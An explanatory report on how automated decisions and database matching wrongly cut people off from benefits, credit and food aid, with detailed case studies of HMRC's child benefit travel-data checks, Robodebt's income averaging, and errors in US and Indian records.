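# Losing access to vital services through automated decisions: wrong records and scores, accountability, and safeguards

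## How access to services came to depend on automated decisions

Public agencies, health plans, lenders and landlords use software to make many of the decisions about who gets income support, medical care, credit or a home. Some of this software applies rules that officials wrote, and some finds patterns in past cases. If the record or the rule behind a decision is wrong, a person who qualifies for a service can lose it.

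Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how much care at home people would get under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, and thousands of residents had their hours cut. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that officials had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, and De Liban eventually figured it out on his own.

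An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes using fixed rules or a learned model. This includes decisions that an official signs but that the software has in practice already settled. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) similarly includes software that effectively replaces an official's decision, but not software that only helps the official. A vital service is one that a person cannot easily go without or replace, such as income support, health care, housing, energy or a bank account. A wrongful denial is the refusal, reduction or stopping of a service for someone entitled to it, so it can include a cut in care hours as well as a closed case.

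An error usually reaches a person in stages. Suppose an employer reports the same month's pay twice, creating a wrong record. The benefits agency's software matches the payroll database against its own list of claimants and finds a household whose income looks too high. A rule (income above the limit) or a score (this case resembles past errors) then produces a flag, which marks the case as possibly ineligible, fraudulent or high-risk. The agency stops the payment and notifies the household by letter, though some programmes must send the letter first. The household appeals, a human reviews the file, and somebody either corrects the error or leaves it. Even after a successful appeal, the error may remain, because the official can restore that month's payment without removing the duplicate entry from the payroll database, where it can trigger another flag at the next check.

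### From judging cases to designing systems

Officials once handled nearly all of these stages. In the Netherlands in the early 1960s, the officials who decided student grants often knew the applicants and had great freedom in deciding how much each one got. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace how computers changed this office. They call it a street-level bureaucracy, meaning that its staff meet the public and have wide discretion in deciding individual cases.

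From the mid-1960s, computers stored student data and printed decisions. To automate each step, the office had to standardise the one before it. Printed decisions required fixed categories of outcome, which required a standard assessment, which in turn required standard data. By the early 1980s, an officer could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law completed the move to what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, in which clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. After another reorganisation around 1996, students began to enter their own data, and the agency connected its system to income data from the tax authorities and personal data from municipalities. At this last, system-level stage, no official handles individual cases, and the most important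 people are those who design the software.

Dutch speeding fines became automated in a similar way, but faster. After 1990, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers sent out the fine. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing, but the new law ended this. At first, the penalty notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

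Bovens and Zouridis do not miss the old office, whose head once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Software does not see how applicants arrive. They also cite research that found decisions were of much better legal quality when expert systems (programs that apply coded legal rules) fully supported them. Most of the errors in that research occurred when the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much.

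One concern is that automation moved discretion from officials to system designers instead of removing it. A designer now has to decide what a vague legal term means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student grant system, for example, coded the rule on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's odd reading of a rule affects every student to whom the rule applies, not just those who meet a particular official.

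Their account rests mainly on two Dutch agencies that applied if/then rules to huge numbers of similar cases, and they leave open whether nursing, teaching or policing would change in the same way. Deciding how much help someone needs to wash and eat seems closer to nursing than to enforcing a speed limit, which may be part of why the Arkansas algorithm worked so badly.

### Decisions without the procedures

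In 2008 the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that software had become the primary decision maker in many programmes, and that it was both deciding individual cases and making rules without the procedures US administrative law requires for each. An agency that decides one person's case must give that person notice and a chance to be heard, while an agency that makes a rule for many people must generally let the public comment first. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code has in effect made a new rule that nobody debated, and the person who loses benefits under it may get no usable explanation.

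Programmers can easily make mistakes when translating rules into code. Citron gives the example of the food stamp programme, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help. The limit had six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. In Colorado, a benefits system launched in September 2004 issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations, many of them because programmers had coded the rules wrongly. The state's food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. The people affected could not readily tell whether the system had the wrong facts about them or had misapplied the law.

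A hearing might not help them either. Citron expected hearing officers to presume that the computer was right. An expert who examined the software might change their minds, but under the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, US courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Deciphering the code is a large one-time expense that could benefit everyone affected by the same fault. Citron predicted that a court would probably refuse it because it would compare the expense with the value of a single claimant's food stamps. The same reasoning applies wherever one fault affects many people and each of them has to appeal alone.

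### What makes a person dependent

Three conditions make a wrong automated decision about a vital service much worse than one about a streaming subscription, which is a nuisance. A person who meets any of these conditions depends on the decision in a way that an ordinary customer does not.

Unlike a shopper turned away by one store, a person denied a vital service may have no other provider to go to. A laid-off worker, for example, cannot apply to a second unemployment insurance scheme, so an error takes away the whole benefit until somebody corrects it.

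People may also have no working route outside the automated system, even where there is an office with a website and a phone line. In *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net*, an opinion article about Connecticut, Scott (2026) points out that digital access requires a working phone, internet, data, a language the system handles, digital skills and time. People who lack these cannot easily correct a wrong record, so the error lasts longer. Axios reports that people wrongly denied benefits can go months without them, even if they later regain eligibility.

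Finally, other services may rely on the same record. Citron describes a federal matching system that was meant to find parents who owed child support but identified the wrong people. Some of them had money taken from their wages and their credit damaged before anyone told them the system had identified them. The links that spared Dutch students from filling in the same form twice could also carry one agency's mistake into another's decisions.

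The harm from an error is roughly what the person loses each month, multiplied by the number of months the error lasts and added up across every service it affects. The monthly loss is greater when there is no other provider, the error lasts longer when there is no route outside the system, and it affects more services when they share a record. A system with a low error rate can therefore do more harm than a less accurate one whose errors people can quickly escape.

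### The case for automation

Human officials also make many mistakes, so none of this is a reason to prefer them by default. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) collects some figures for the United States. It puts the share of SNAP denials that are incorrect at 44%, though a denial can be incorrect on procedure alone, so not all of those applicants necessarily qualified. Estimates of the error rate in the Labor Department's workers' compensation system range from 20% to 40%. As of 2017, injured veterans waited five to seven years on average for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died waiting.

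Speed matters most when many people need help at once. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits that states paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. Software can also treat similar cases alike, which human adjudicators often fail to do. Magesh and colleagues describe a "benefits roulette" in which the outcome may depend more on which adjudicator gets a case than on the facts in the file. Automation saves money too. Citron reports that Florida cut its benefits workforce by 43% after automating, and that Texas expected to shed 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. But these cuts also remove workers who might have noticed a mistake.

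The strongest use of automation may be renewing cover without paperwork. Many people lose cover through procedural termination, which happens when they miss a deadline or a document, even though nobody has found them ineligible. This risk is about to grow because the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in 2025, requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work or are exempt, and requires states to check their eligibility at least twice a year. CHAI's *AI in Medicaid Enrollment* (2026) warns that eligible people may drop out over documentation gaps, and treats automatic checks against workforce, benefits and disability data as critical to reducing the burden. For example, people whose wage records already show that they work would not need to send in a pay stub.

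Automation also finds improper payments. Nationally, 10.62% of SNAP payments by value were wrong in fiscal 2025, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. This includes both overpayments and underpayments, and most of the errors were unintentional. Most states with an error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs, which could affect 35 states based on the 2025 figures. But the Brookings Institution, a research group, warns that the error rate does not count applicants who were wrongly rejected, according to News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A state can therefore lower its rate while eligible families go without food aid.

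It matters a good deal whether software may approve or refuse applications on its own, because wrong approvals waste public money while wrong refusals harm the applicant. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026) summarises an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose between reducing wrongful removals and reducing their exposure to federal penalties for keeping ineligible people enrolled.

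### What agencies use in 2026

Most of the software in the cases above is rules-based, meaning that it applies conditions people wrote. The same facts always give the same answer, and an auditor with access to the code can in principle find the faulty line. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people without machine learning. Machine-learning models instead estimate from past data how likely something is, and often produce a risk score. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that scores SNAP cases for likely errors so that workers know which to check first. The vendor says the system helped workers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. Nevada says that nobody has been wrongly denied or delayed as a result.

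AI language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate text, are the newest addition. They can extract a figure from a scanned pay stub or a doctor's handwritten note, which older rules-based software did badly or not at all. But their answers can vary or contain invented facts. Code for America's *Identifying Use Cases for AI in Medicaid Delivery* advises against using generative AI for repeatable calculations or for critical decisions that need human judgment. Mello and Nagireddy would also avoid using AI for subjective tests such as "medical frailty", one of the grounds for exemption from the Medicaid work rules. By September 2026, six state agencies had committed to AI tools for the new Medicaid checks and 21 more were considering them.

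Many current tools assist with decisions but don't make them. Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, is piloting the SNAP Policy Navigator with the AI company Anthropic. The tool is built on federal regulations and state manuals and helps caseworkers interpret the rules (Levinson, 2026, *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support*). StateScoop reports that the partners also plan to have Anthropic's model Claude review eligibility documents and draft letters to recipients. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information for unemployment claims. In California, the health plan Kern Family uses an AI phone agent to help members book appointments with staff who check their Medicaid applications. The agent has handled more than 800,000 calls, which would have cost an estimated $2.4 million in staff, according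 to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*.

The distinction between old and new software is not always clear. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* documents experiments in which language models translated SNAP and Medicaid policy into program code. An ordinary rules-based program would then apply the rules the model had written, so the mistranslation problem Citron described could recur, with a language model making the errors instead of a programmer.

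Good evidence on whether these tools help is scarce, so the trial by Magesh and colleagues is valuable. They worked with Colorado's labor department on unemployment claims, where an adjudicator often has to question both the worker and the employer about why a job ended. One language model suggested topics to follow up, such as a point on which the two accounts conflicted. The adjudicator chose among them, and a second model drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit. The researchers tested the system in a randomised trial on real past cases, and reviewers from the agency's quality team scored the results. The AI-assisted work was much better than the historical files, and the adjudicators liked the system. But adjudicators without it did just as well in the trial, and just as fast, so comparing the AI-assisted work only with the old files would have overstated the software's benefit.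 The tool may have reduced the variation between adjudicators. The trial used models that Colorado could run on its own secure servers, so it is weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Michigan has gone ahead with less public evidence. Its Case Accuracy Review Assistant, MiCARA, combines AI with rules-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a SNAP case. The state says the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform that hosts generative and other machine-learning models, and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. In three months, MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, an average of under $9 a review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the state's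 branch of the American Civil Liberties Union has asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English.

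## Wrong records and false matches between databases

Automated rules and scores often use facts about a person from a database that another organisation built for its own purposes. Agencies get these facts through data matching, or comparing records in two or more databases to find the same person and spot discrepancies. For example, a tax authority might compare its list of benefit claimants with a list of airline passengers to find parents who have left the country. Claimants usually play no part in this, so they may first learn of a mistake when their payments stop.

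### How data matching works

The agency first chooses identifying fields that both databases contain. A national identity or insurance number works best, but many databases don't include one. Airlines, for example, do not ask British passengers for a National Insurance number. Without such a number, the agency has to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

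Exact matching accepts two records as the same person only if the chosen fields are identical. It would miss a match if one database has Siobhán O'Neill and the other has Siobhan Oneill. Approximate matching allows for such differences by scoring how similar two records are and accepting pairs above a threshold. In the standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, a matching field adds more to the score if it would rarely match by chance, so a shared rare surname adds more than a shared surname of Smith. Lowering the threshold finds more of the true matches but also links more records that belong to different people.

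Even a name and a full date of birth may not be enough to identify someone with a common name. Suppose 5,000 adults have the same name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years, or about 25,600 days. Each of them has about an 18% chance of sharing a full birth date with at least one of the others (1 − (1 − 1/25,600)^4,999).

The agency then draws an inference from the match. If an airline recorded a woman's departure and nobody recorded her return, the agency may conclude that she has moved abroad. This can be wrong even if both records are hers, because she may have come home by ferry. A missed match can lead to the same false conclusion. If her return ticket has a different spelling of her name, the software may link her to the outward flight but not to the flight home.

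Other faults come from the records. An address may be years out of date, or a clerk may have merged two people into one file. Data can also be good enough for its original purpose but not for a new one. Airlines send passenger lists to the government before departure so that officials know who intends to travel. If someone on the list misses the flight, the error matters little for that purpose but a lot to an agency that wants to know where the person lives.

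### Flight records and child benefit

All of these faults appeared when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used travel records to decide whose child benefit to stop. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child in 2026-27. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. After a parent claims for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a family can move abroad and keep receiving the money for years. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million in 2024-25 because of fraud and error of all kinds, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit. Claimants moving abroad was one of the most common causes.

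In 2021 HMRC began discussing travel data with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The law that allowed them to share it required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office the names, National Insurance numbers, birth dates and addresses of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared these with airline data and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

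Both departments knew the data had gaps. The airline records included people who had cancelled or missed their flights. The pilot left out ferries and the Channel Tunnel, so someone who flew out and came back by train could appear not to have returned. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and data on people entering was not available on the systems the Home Office used for sharing. The Home Office advised HMRC to treat a match only as a starting point for further enquiries.

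Experienced HMRC staff looked up each matched claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and dropped the case if the claimant still seemed to be working in the UK. This check could not help self-employed people. If the checks did not rule out a case, HMRC opened an enquiry and immediately suspended the payment, and the parent had to prove that the family lived in the UK.

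### Base rates, and why half the matches were wrong

The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 14% of them, 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death and 527 after the PAYE check. It opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 2,245 claimants (61%) ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that a full programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent.

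The 61% covers only the cases left after staff had removed some of the bad matches. The error rate of the matching itself must also include the 527 they removed. Adding these to the 1,411 families HMRC found eligible after an enquiry gives 1,938 wrong matches out of the 4,183 that HMRC investigated, or 46%. The table leaves out the 79 cases that HMRC removed for other reasons.

| Families in the pilot | Matched | Not matched |
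|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 2,245 | Unknown |
| Eligible | 1,938 | 195,738, less the unknown number above |

Although 46% of the matches were wrong, they affected only about 1% of the eligible families in the sample:

- Share of matches that were wrong: 1,938 ÷ (1,938 + 2,245) = 46%
- Share of eligible families wrongly matched: 1,938 ÷ (1,938 + 195,738) = 1.0%

The two figures differ so much because of the base rate, the share of people checked who really have the condition the agency is looking for. HMRC found that about 1.1% of the sample was ineligible. Since nearly 99% of the families were eligible, an error that affected 1% of them produced almost as many matches as all the real cases did.

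With a lower base rate, a larger share of the matches are wrong, even if the method stays the same. If only 0.1% of the 200,000 families had been ineligible, the Home Office would have found at most 200 real cases alongside nearly 2,000 false ones, so at most about one match in eleven would have been right. The base rate could fall in a similar way if HMRC checked the same families every year, because ineligible families would drop out after the first check, while eligible families who travel a lot could match again.

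In its equality assessment, HMRC expected the programme to affect less than 1% of eligible child benefit recipients and to cause them a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was reasonable, but at the pilot's rates, checking all 6.9 million families would wrongly match about 67,000 eligible ones, and about 49,000 of those would still face an enquiry after the PAYE check.

These figures do not measure how many ineligible families the Home Office missed. If it had missed another 2,245, the true base rate would be about 2.2% and the method would have found only half of the ineligible families, yet the 46% would be the same and the 1% would barely change. To find out, HMRC would have to investigate a random sample of the families who did not match.

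The count of ineligible families is also less certain than it looks, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible. Appeals overturned about 14% of the pilot's decisions against claimants, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. This may explain why HMRC's chief executive told Parliament in November 2025 that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found non-compliance (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee*, 2025), while the later audit found 61%.

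### What changed in the first rollout

When HMRC began the wider rollout in August 2025, it moved the PAYE check from the start of the enquiry to the end, by which point the family had already lost its payments. It had planned to use staff with experience of tax credit investigations, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC considered the check too complicated for them because telling a current UK job from, say, an occupational pension takes some judgement.

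HMRC also wrote a new letter for anyone whose records showed a trip to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It had 14 pages and 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot, and asked for documents such as payslips and letters from a school and a doctor. HMRC added questions because some people who move to Europe can keep their child benefit under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and the pilot had shown that it needed more information to identify them. But HMRC sent the letter to every traveller to the area, whatever their nationality, without testing it first. It could not tell the National Audit Office how many families received the letter, though it believes that most did.

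The last change was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout data covered five years. The data-sharing agreement allowed this, but HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun. HMRC said it had not noticed because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. This is a little puzzling, since five years contain many more journeys that could lack a return record. A stable share is also weak evidence that the matches are correct. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question a claim for a child who had not yet been born at the time of the supposed absence.

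Operations, analysis and policy staff agreed the changes to the check and the letter at a workshop in May 2025, where they felt able to make these decisions themselves. An internal audit later found that no single senior official was responsible for the programme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these decisions. The staff who ran the programme had not consulted HMRC's customer service specialists about the letters. The cross-government board that oversees this kind of data sharing approved the wider rollout in summer 2025 based on the pilot, without knowing that HMRC had dropped the pilot's main safeguard. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter outside the board's remit, but the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes.

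By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments in all of them. It said it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments and judged the evidence. But without the PAYE check, staff had little information at the start apart from the match, so the match largely determined whose payments they suspended.

Some of the people affected had not left the country. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that one woman's payments stopped because of a trip to Norway for a wedding that was cancelled, and another's because of a flight she missed while in intensive care. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, had no passport and had never been to Spain, where HMRC said she had moved. She thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until the money did not arrive.

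A gap in the data can affect one group more than others, as it did in Northern Ireland. People there often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records them. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 families in Northern Ireland and found 744 (90%) eligible. The figure for the whole rollout was about 60%.

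HMRC was slow to see the problem because it mainly tracked how much fraud and error it found. Calls from affected claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, while complaints about child benefit in general did not increase. HMRC realised around mid-October that it needed to act, but it opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October (5,240) than in any other. It stopped opening them at the end of the month. It then brought back a simpler PAYE check, which restored 5,327 families' payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, apologised, and gave claimants another four weeks to reply.

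The missing PAYE check does not seem to explain the whole affair, because many eligible families would probably have lost their payments even with it in place, as 1,411 did in the pilot. The restored check cleared 5,327 families, while HMRC had to clear another 8,829 in other ways. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament that HMRC could not fully separate the families cleared by PAYE from those who sent in evidence, so some of the 8,829 might also have passed an early PAYE check.

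The share of investigated matches that proved ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes this to the telephone route, which made it easier to confirm eligibility, and says the simpler PAYE check also gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. If so, some families cleared by that check may not have qualified. The longer period and the Irish border problem could also have made the matches less accurate, and the published figures don't show which of these explanations account for the fall.

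HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had originally assumed for the year. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or several years of payments for most families, so the estimate must include future payments that HMRC expects it would otherwise have made. It also doesn't deduct the cost of putting things right. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cites the small total as a sign that claimants' experience was not too bad, but it may mostly reflect how few people asked. HMRC paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, and 51 is less than 0.4% of the eligible families whose payments it had suspended.

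### How many families lost payments wrongly

Published counts of the eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended range from 3,673 to about 17,000, partly because HMRC was still working through the cases and partly because some counts measure different things.

The lowest figure, 3,673, is the number of families HMRC had confirmed as eligible by 31 October 2025, according to The Detail. The Treasury Committee (2026) puts that at about 15% of the total, and most cases were still open. The National Audit Office's press summary gives "over 8000", which corresponds to the 8,829 families HMRC confirmed as eligible through an enquiry. It leaves out the 5,327 families whom the restored PAYE check cleared, who had also lost their payments. The full audit counts both groups, giving 14,156.

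The highest figures come from the government's updates to Parliament over the next two months. Tomlinson gave 14,994 for the end of November (*Child Benefit*, 2025). In January, Tomlinson reported 1,109 non-compliant claims and 5,637 open ones (*Child Benefit*, 2026), which leaves 17,048 of the 23,794 claims that were neither. HMRC later found that it had wrongly included cases it had assessed for risk but never opened (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026), and it lowered all three early figures.

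| Families | Counted up to | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,673 | 31 October 2025 | Early count, which HMRC later cut to about 2,500 | The Detail |
| Over 8,000 | April 2026 | Eligible after an enquiry, without those the PAYE check cleared | National Audit Office |
| 14,994 | 30 November 2025 | Early count, which HMRC later cut to about 10,800 | Tomlinson |
| 17,048 | 31 December 2025 | Early count, which HMRC later cut to about 12,800 | Tomlinson |
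| 13,700 | February 2026 | First count after HMRC's statisticians checked the data | Beyond the Vote |
| 14,156 | April 2026 | Eligible after an enquiry or cleared by the PAYE check | National Audit Office |
| 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | Latest count, including decisions HMRC reversed on review | Marks |

The best figure is therefore that about 14,400 of the 23,800 families, or 60%, were eligible. HMRC had found about 9,300 ineligible, and around 100 cases were still open. Early reports erred in the other direction. They said only 4.3% of the families were claiming incorrectly, which was too low because HMRC didn't settle most of the ineligible cases until January and February 2026. The ineligible total has since fallen from 9,600 to about 9,300 as people asked for a review and won.

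### The second rollout

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It now does the PAYE check first and gives families at least a month to reply before suspending anything. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. The first form has at most 18 questions, and parents can send evidence online.

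Of about 650 cases that HMRC had closed by late July, almost half were ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with 39% in the first rollout, but that figure includes 5,327 families whom the PAYE check would now remove at the start. Without them, about half of the decided cases in the first rollout were ineligible too. On these early results, the enquiries left after the check are no more accurate than before. The ineligible share may still rise, because HMRC tended to close eligible cases first last time and about 3,400 of the new cases are still open. The clearer improvement is that an eligible family now keeps its money while it answers the letter.

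HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast over five years. To make up some of the shortfall, it is considering deliberately extending the period it searches for absences, which it previously did by mistake. It promises not to open enquiries about absences before the child benefit award, and to avoid investigating the same people again for the same reason.

### Strangers, the living dead and merged households

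In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the large US credit bureaus. The report included an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom American businesses may not deal. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it instead. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Comparing birth dates too would have ruled out many of the people it flagged. Because so few people are on the list, nearly everyone who matches by name alone is not the person listed.

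Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the period in question could seek damages over the inaccurate alerts. The majority thought the others had not suffered a concrete harm, because their false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's own files.

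A record can also be wrong before anyone matches it. The US Social Security Administration, which runs the country's public pensions, receives about three million reports of deaths a year from states, funeral homes, relatives and others. One wrong digit in a Social Security number can lead the agency to record a living person as dead. In March 2025 the agency said that fewer than a third of 1% of the reports were errors needing correction. The reports are far more accurate than HMRC's matches, but the errors could still affect nearly 10,000 people a year. A false death record has unusually broad consequences because it can stop a person's pension and health cover and lead a bank to freeze their account. The agency gives people who prove they are alive a letter to show to other organisations.

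The Indian state of Telangana combined records from many departments into profiles of whole households. Its system, Samagra Vedika, uses approximate matching to decide which records belong to the same person or family, and officials used the results to find households that seemed too well off for subsidised food. An Al Jazeera investigation in 2024 described how Bismillah Bee lost her food ration because the system recorded her late husband, Syed Ali, as a car owner. He had pulled a rickshaw for a living, and the car belonged to a different man, Syed Hyder Ali.

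According to the same investigation, Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. After India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check cancelled cards in 2022, officials reviewed about 206,000 requests and found at least 15,471 of the households eligible, or 7.5%. That percentage covers only processed review requests, so it is not the error rate for all the cancellations, some of which may have had nothing to do with the software. When a system merges records by household, a false match for one member can deprive the whole family of food.

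### Why corrections do not reach the copies

Each of these people had to get an error corrected in more than one place. Agencies and companies often work from a copy of a database because it is faster than querying the original. When the owner corrects the original, the copy stays wrong until somebody updates it. For example, the US government distributes a version of its death file to banks and other subscribers, with regular updates that mark which entries to add, change or delete. A bank that skips an update may keep treating a living customer as dead. If the bank has passed the entry on to another company, the Social Security Administration may not know that the second copy exists.

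Decisions based on a wrong record can also remain in effect after the record is corrected. Suppose a false match leads an agency to demand repayment of a benefit, and the unpaid debt lowers the person's credit score. Deleting the match does not cancel the debt or restore the score, because those are separate records in other systems.

HMRC restored Tina Pearson's payments a week after she got in touch, but the record of the trip to Spain came from the Home Office, which she had to contact separately. She worried that someone had stolen her identity. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other UK benefits, is now looking at whether it could use the same travel data. If it starts doing so before the Home Office has removed the record, she may have to prove to another department that she does not live in Spain.

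## Rules that calculate the wrong entitlement

Software can calculate the wrong entitlement even when every fact it uses about a person is correct. The fault is then in the rule, so correcting the person's record does not fix it.

### How law becomes code

A computer cannot settle a law's unclear points case by case, so policy staff settle them in advance. They split a provision into conditions that a person either meets or doesn't, and choose a piece of data to test each one. If the law refers to income in a particular fortnight and the agency holds only an annual figure, they have to decide how to get a fortnightly one. They record these choices in a specification, which programmers turn into code. Testers then run invented cases to check that the program's answers match the specification.

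These tests cannot detect a specification that misreads the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies, advises them to start testing from the legislation itself, test again after every change, and keep monitoring decisions as long as the system runs.

If the law says an agency "must" cancel a payment when two conditions are met, a programmer can write that as an if/then rule. But the word "may" gives the official a discretion, a choice that depends on the person's circumstances, and no database field contains the answer. The Ombudsman tells agencies not to automate a discretion without independent legal advice, because Australian courts have not settled whether a human has to exercise it.

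Entitlement rules can go wrong in four main ways. An agency can adopt a rule that contradicts the law, or fail to update its code when the law changes. Its staff can make a mistake in the specification or the code, so that the program refuses people the agency meant to accept. Or the program can work as designed but use a formula that omits facts about a person's needs.

### Robodebt: a rule that contradicted the law

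Centrelink, Australia's benefits service, calculated income support by the fortnight, and claimants reported their earnings for each fortnight. From 2004 a computer compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 of them. In 2015 the government adopted a budget measure to pursue far more discrepancies, dating back to 2010-11, and expected to recover A$1.5 billion.

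Software took over most of the work in July 2016. It sent people letters asking them to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for years when they no longer had the payslips. If they did not reply or could not give the details, the software used income averaging, which spreads a person's total earnings evenly over the period. The government estimated that the system could send 20,000 notices a week, as many as the cases staff had investigated in a year. Critics soon called the system Robodebt.

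Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She reports all this correctly. The tax office has her income for the year recorded as A$26,000, and the software divides it by 26. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

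| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefit (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$100 |

The software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a debt notice for A$5,850. She owes nothing, because averaging assigned half her wages to the months when she earned none.

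Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, writes in The Conversation that students are especially exposed to these errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Michigan's unemployment fraud system spread earnings over time in much the same way.

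The scheme was unlawful because the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an average does not show. It also left people to disprove debts that the government had never established. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow this use of averaging, and a law firm said the same in a draft opinion in 2018. Terry Carney, a legal scholar who then sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal the ruling or apply it to anyone else, so people who never appealed went on paying.

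In November 2019, facing a test case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It stopped raising debts from averaging alone, and in May 2020 it scrapped the scheme and promised refunds.

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. A higher count of 526,000 people probably includes some whose debts did not depend on averaging. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million to recoup A$785 million, so after the refunds it had lost most of what it spent.

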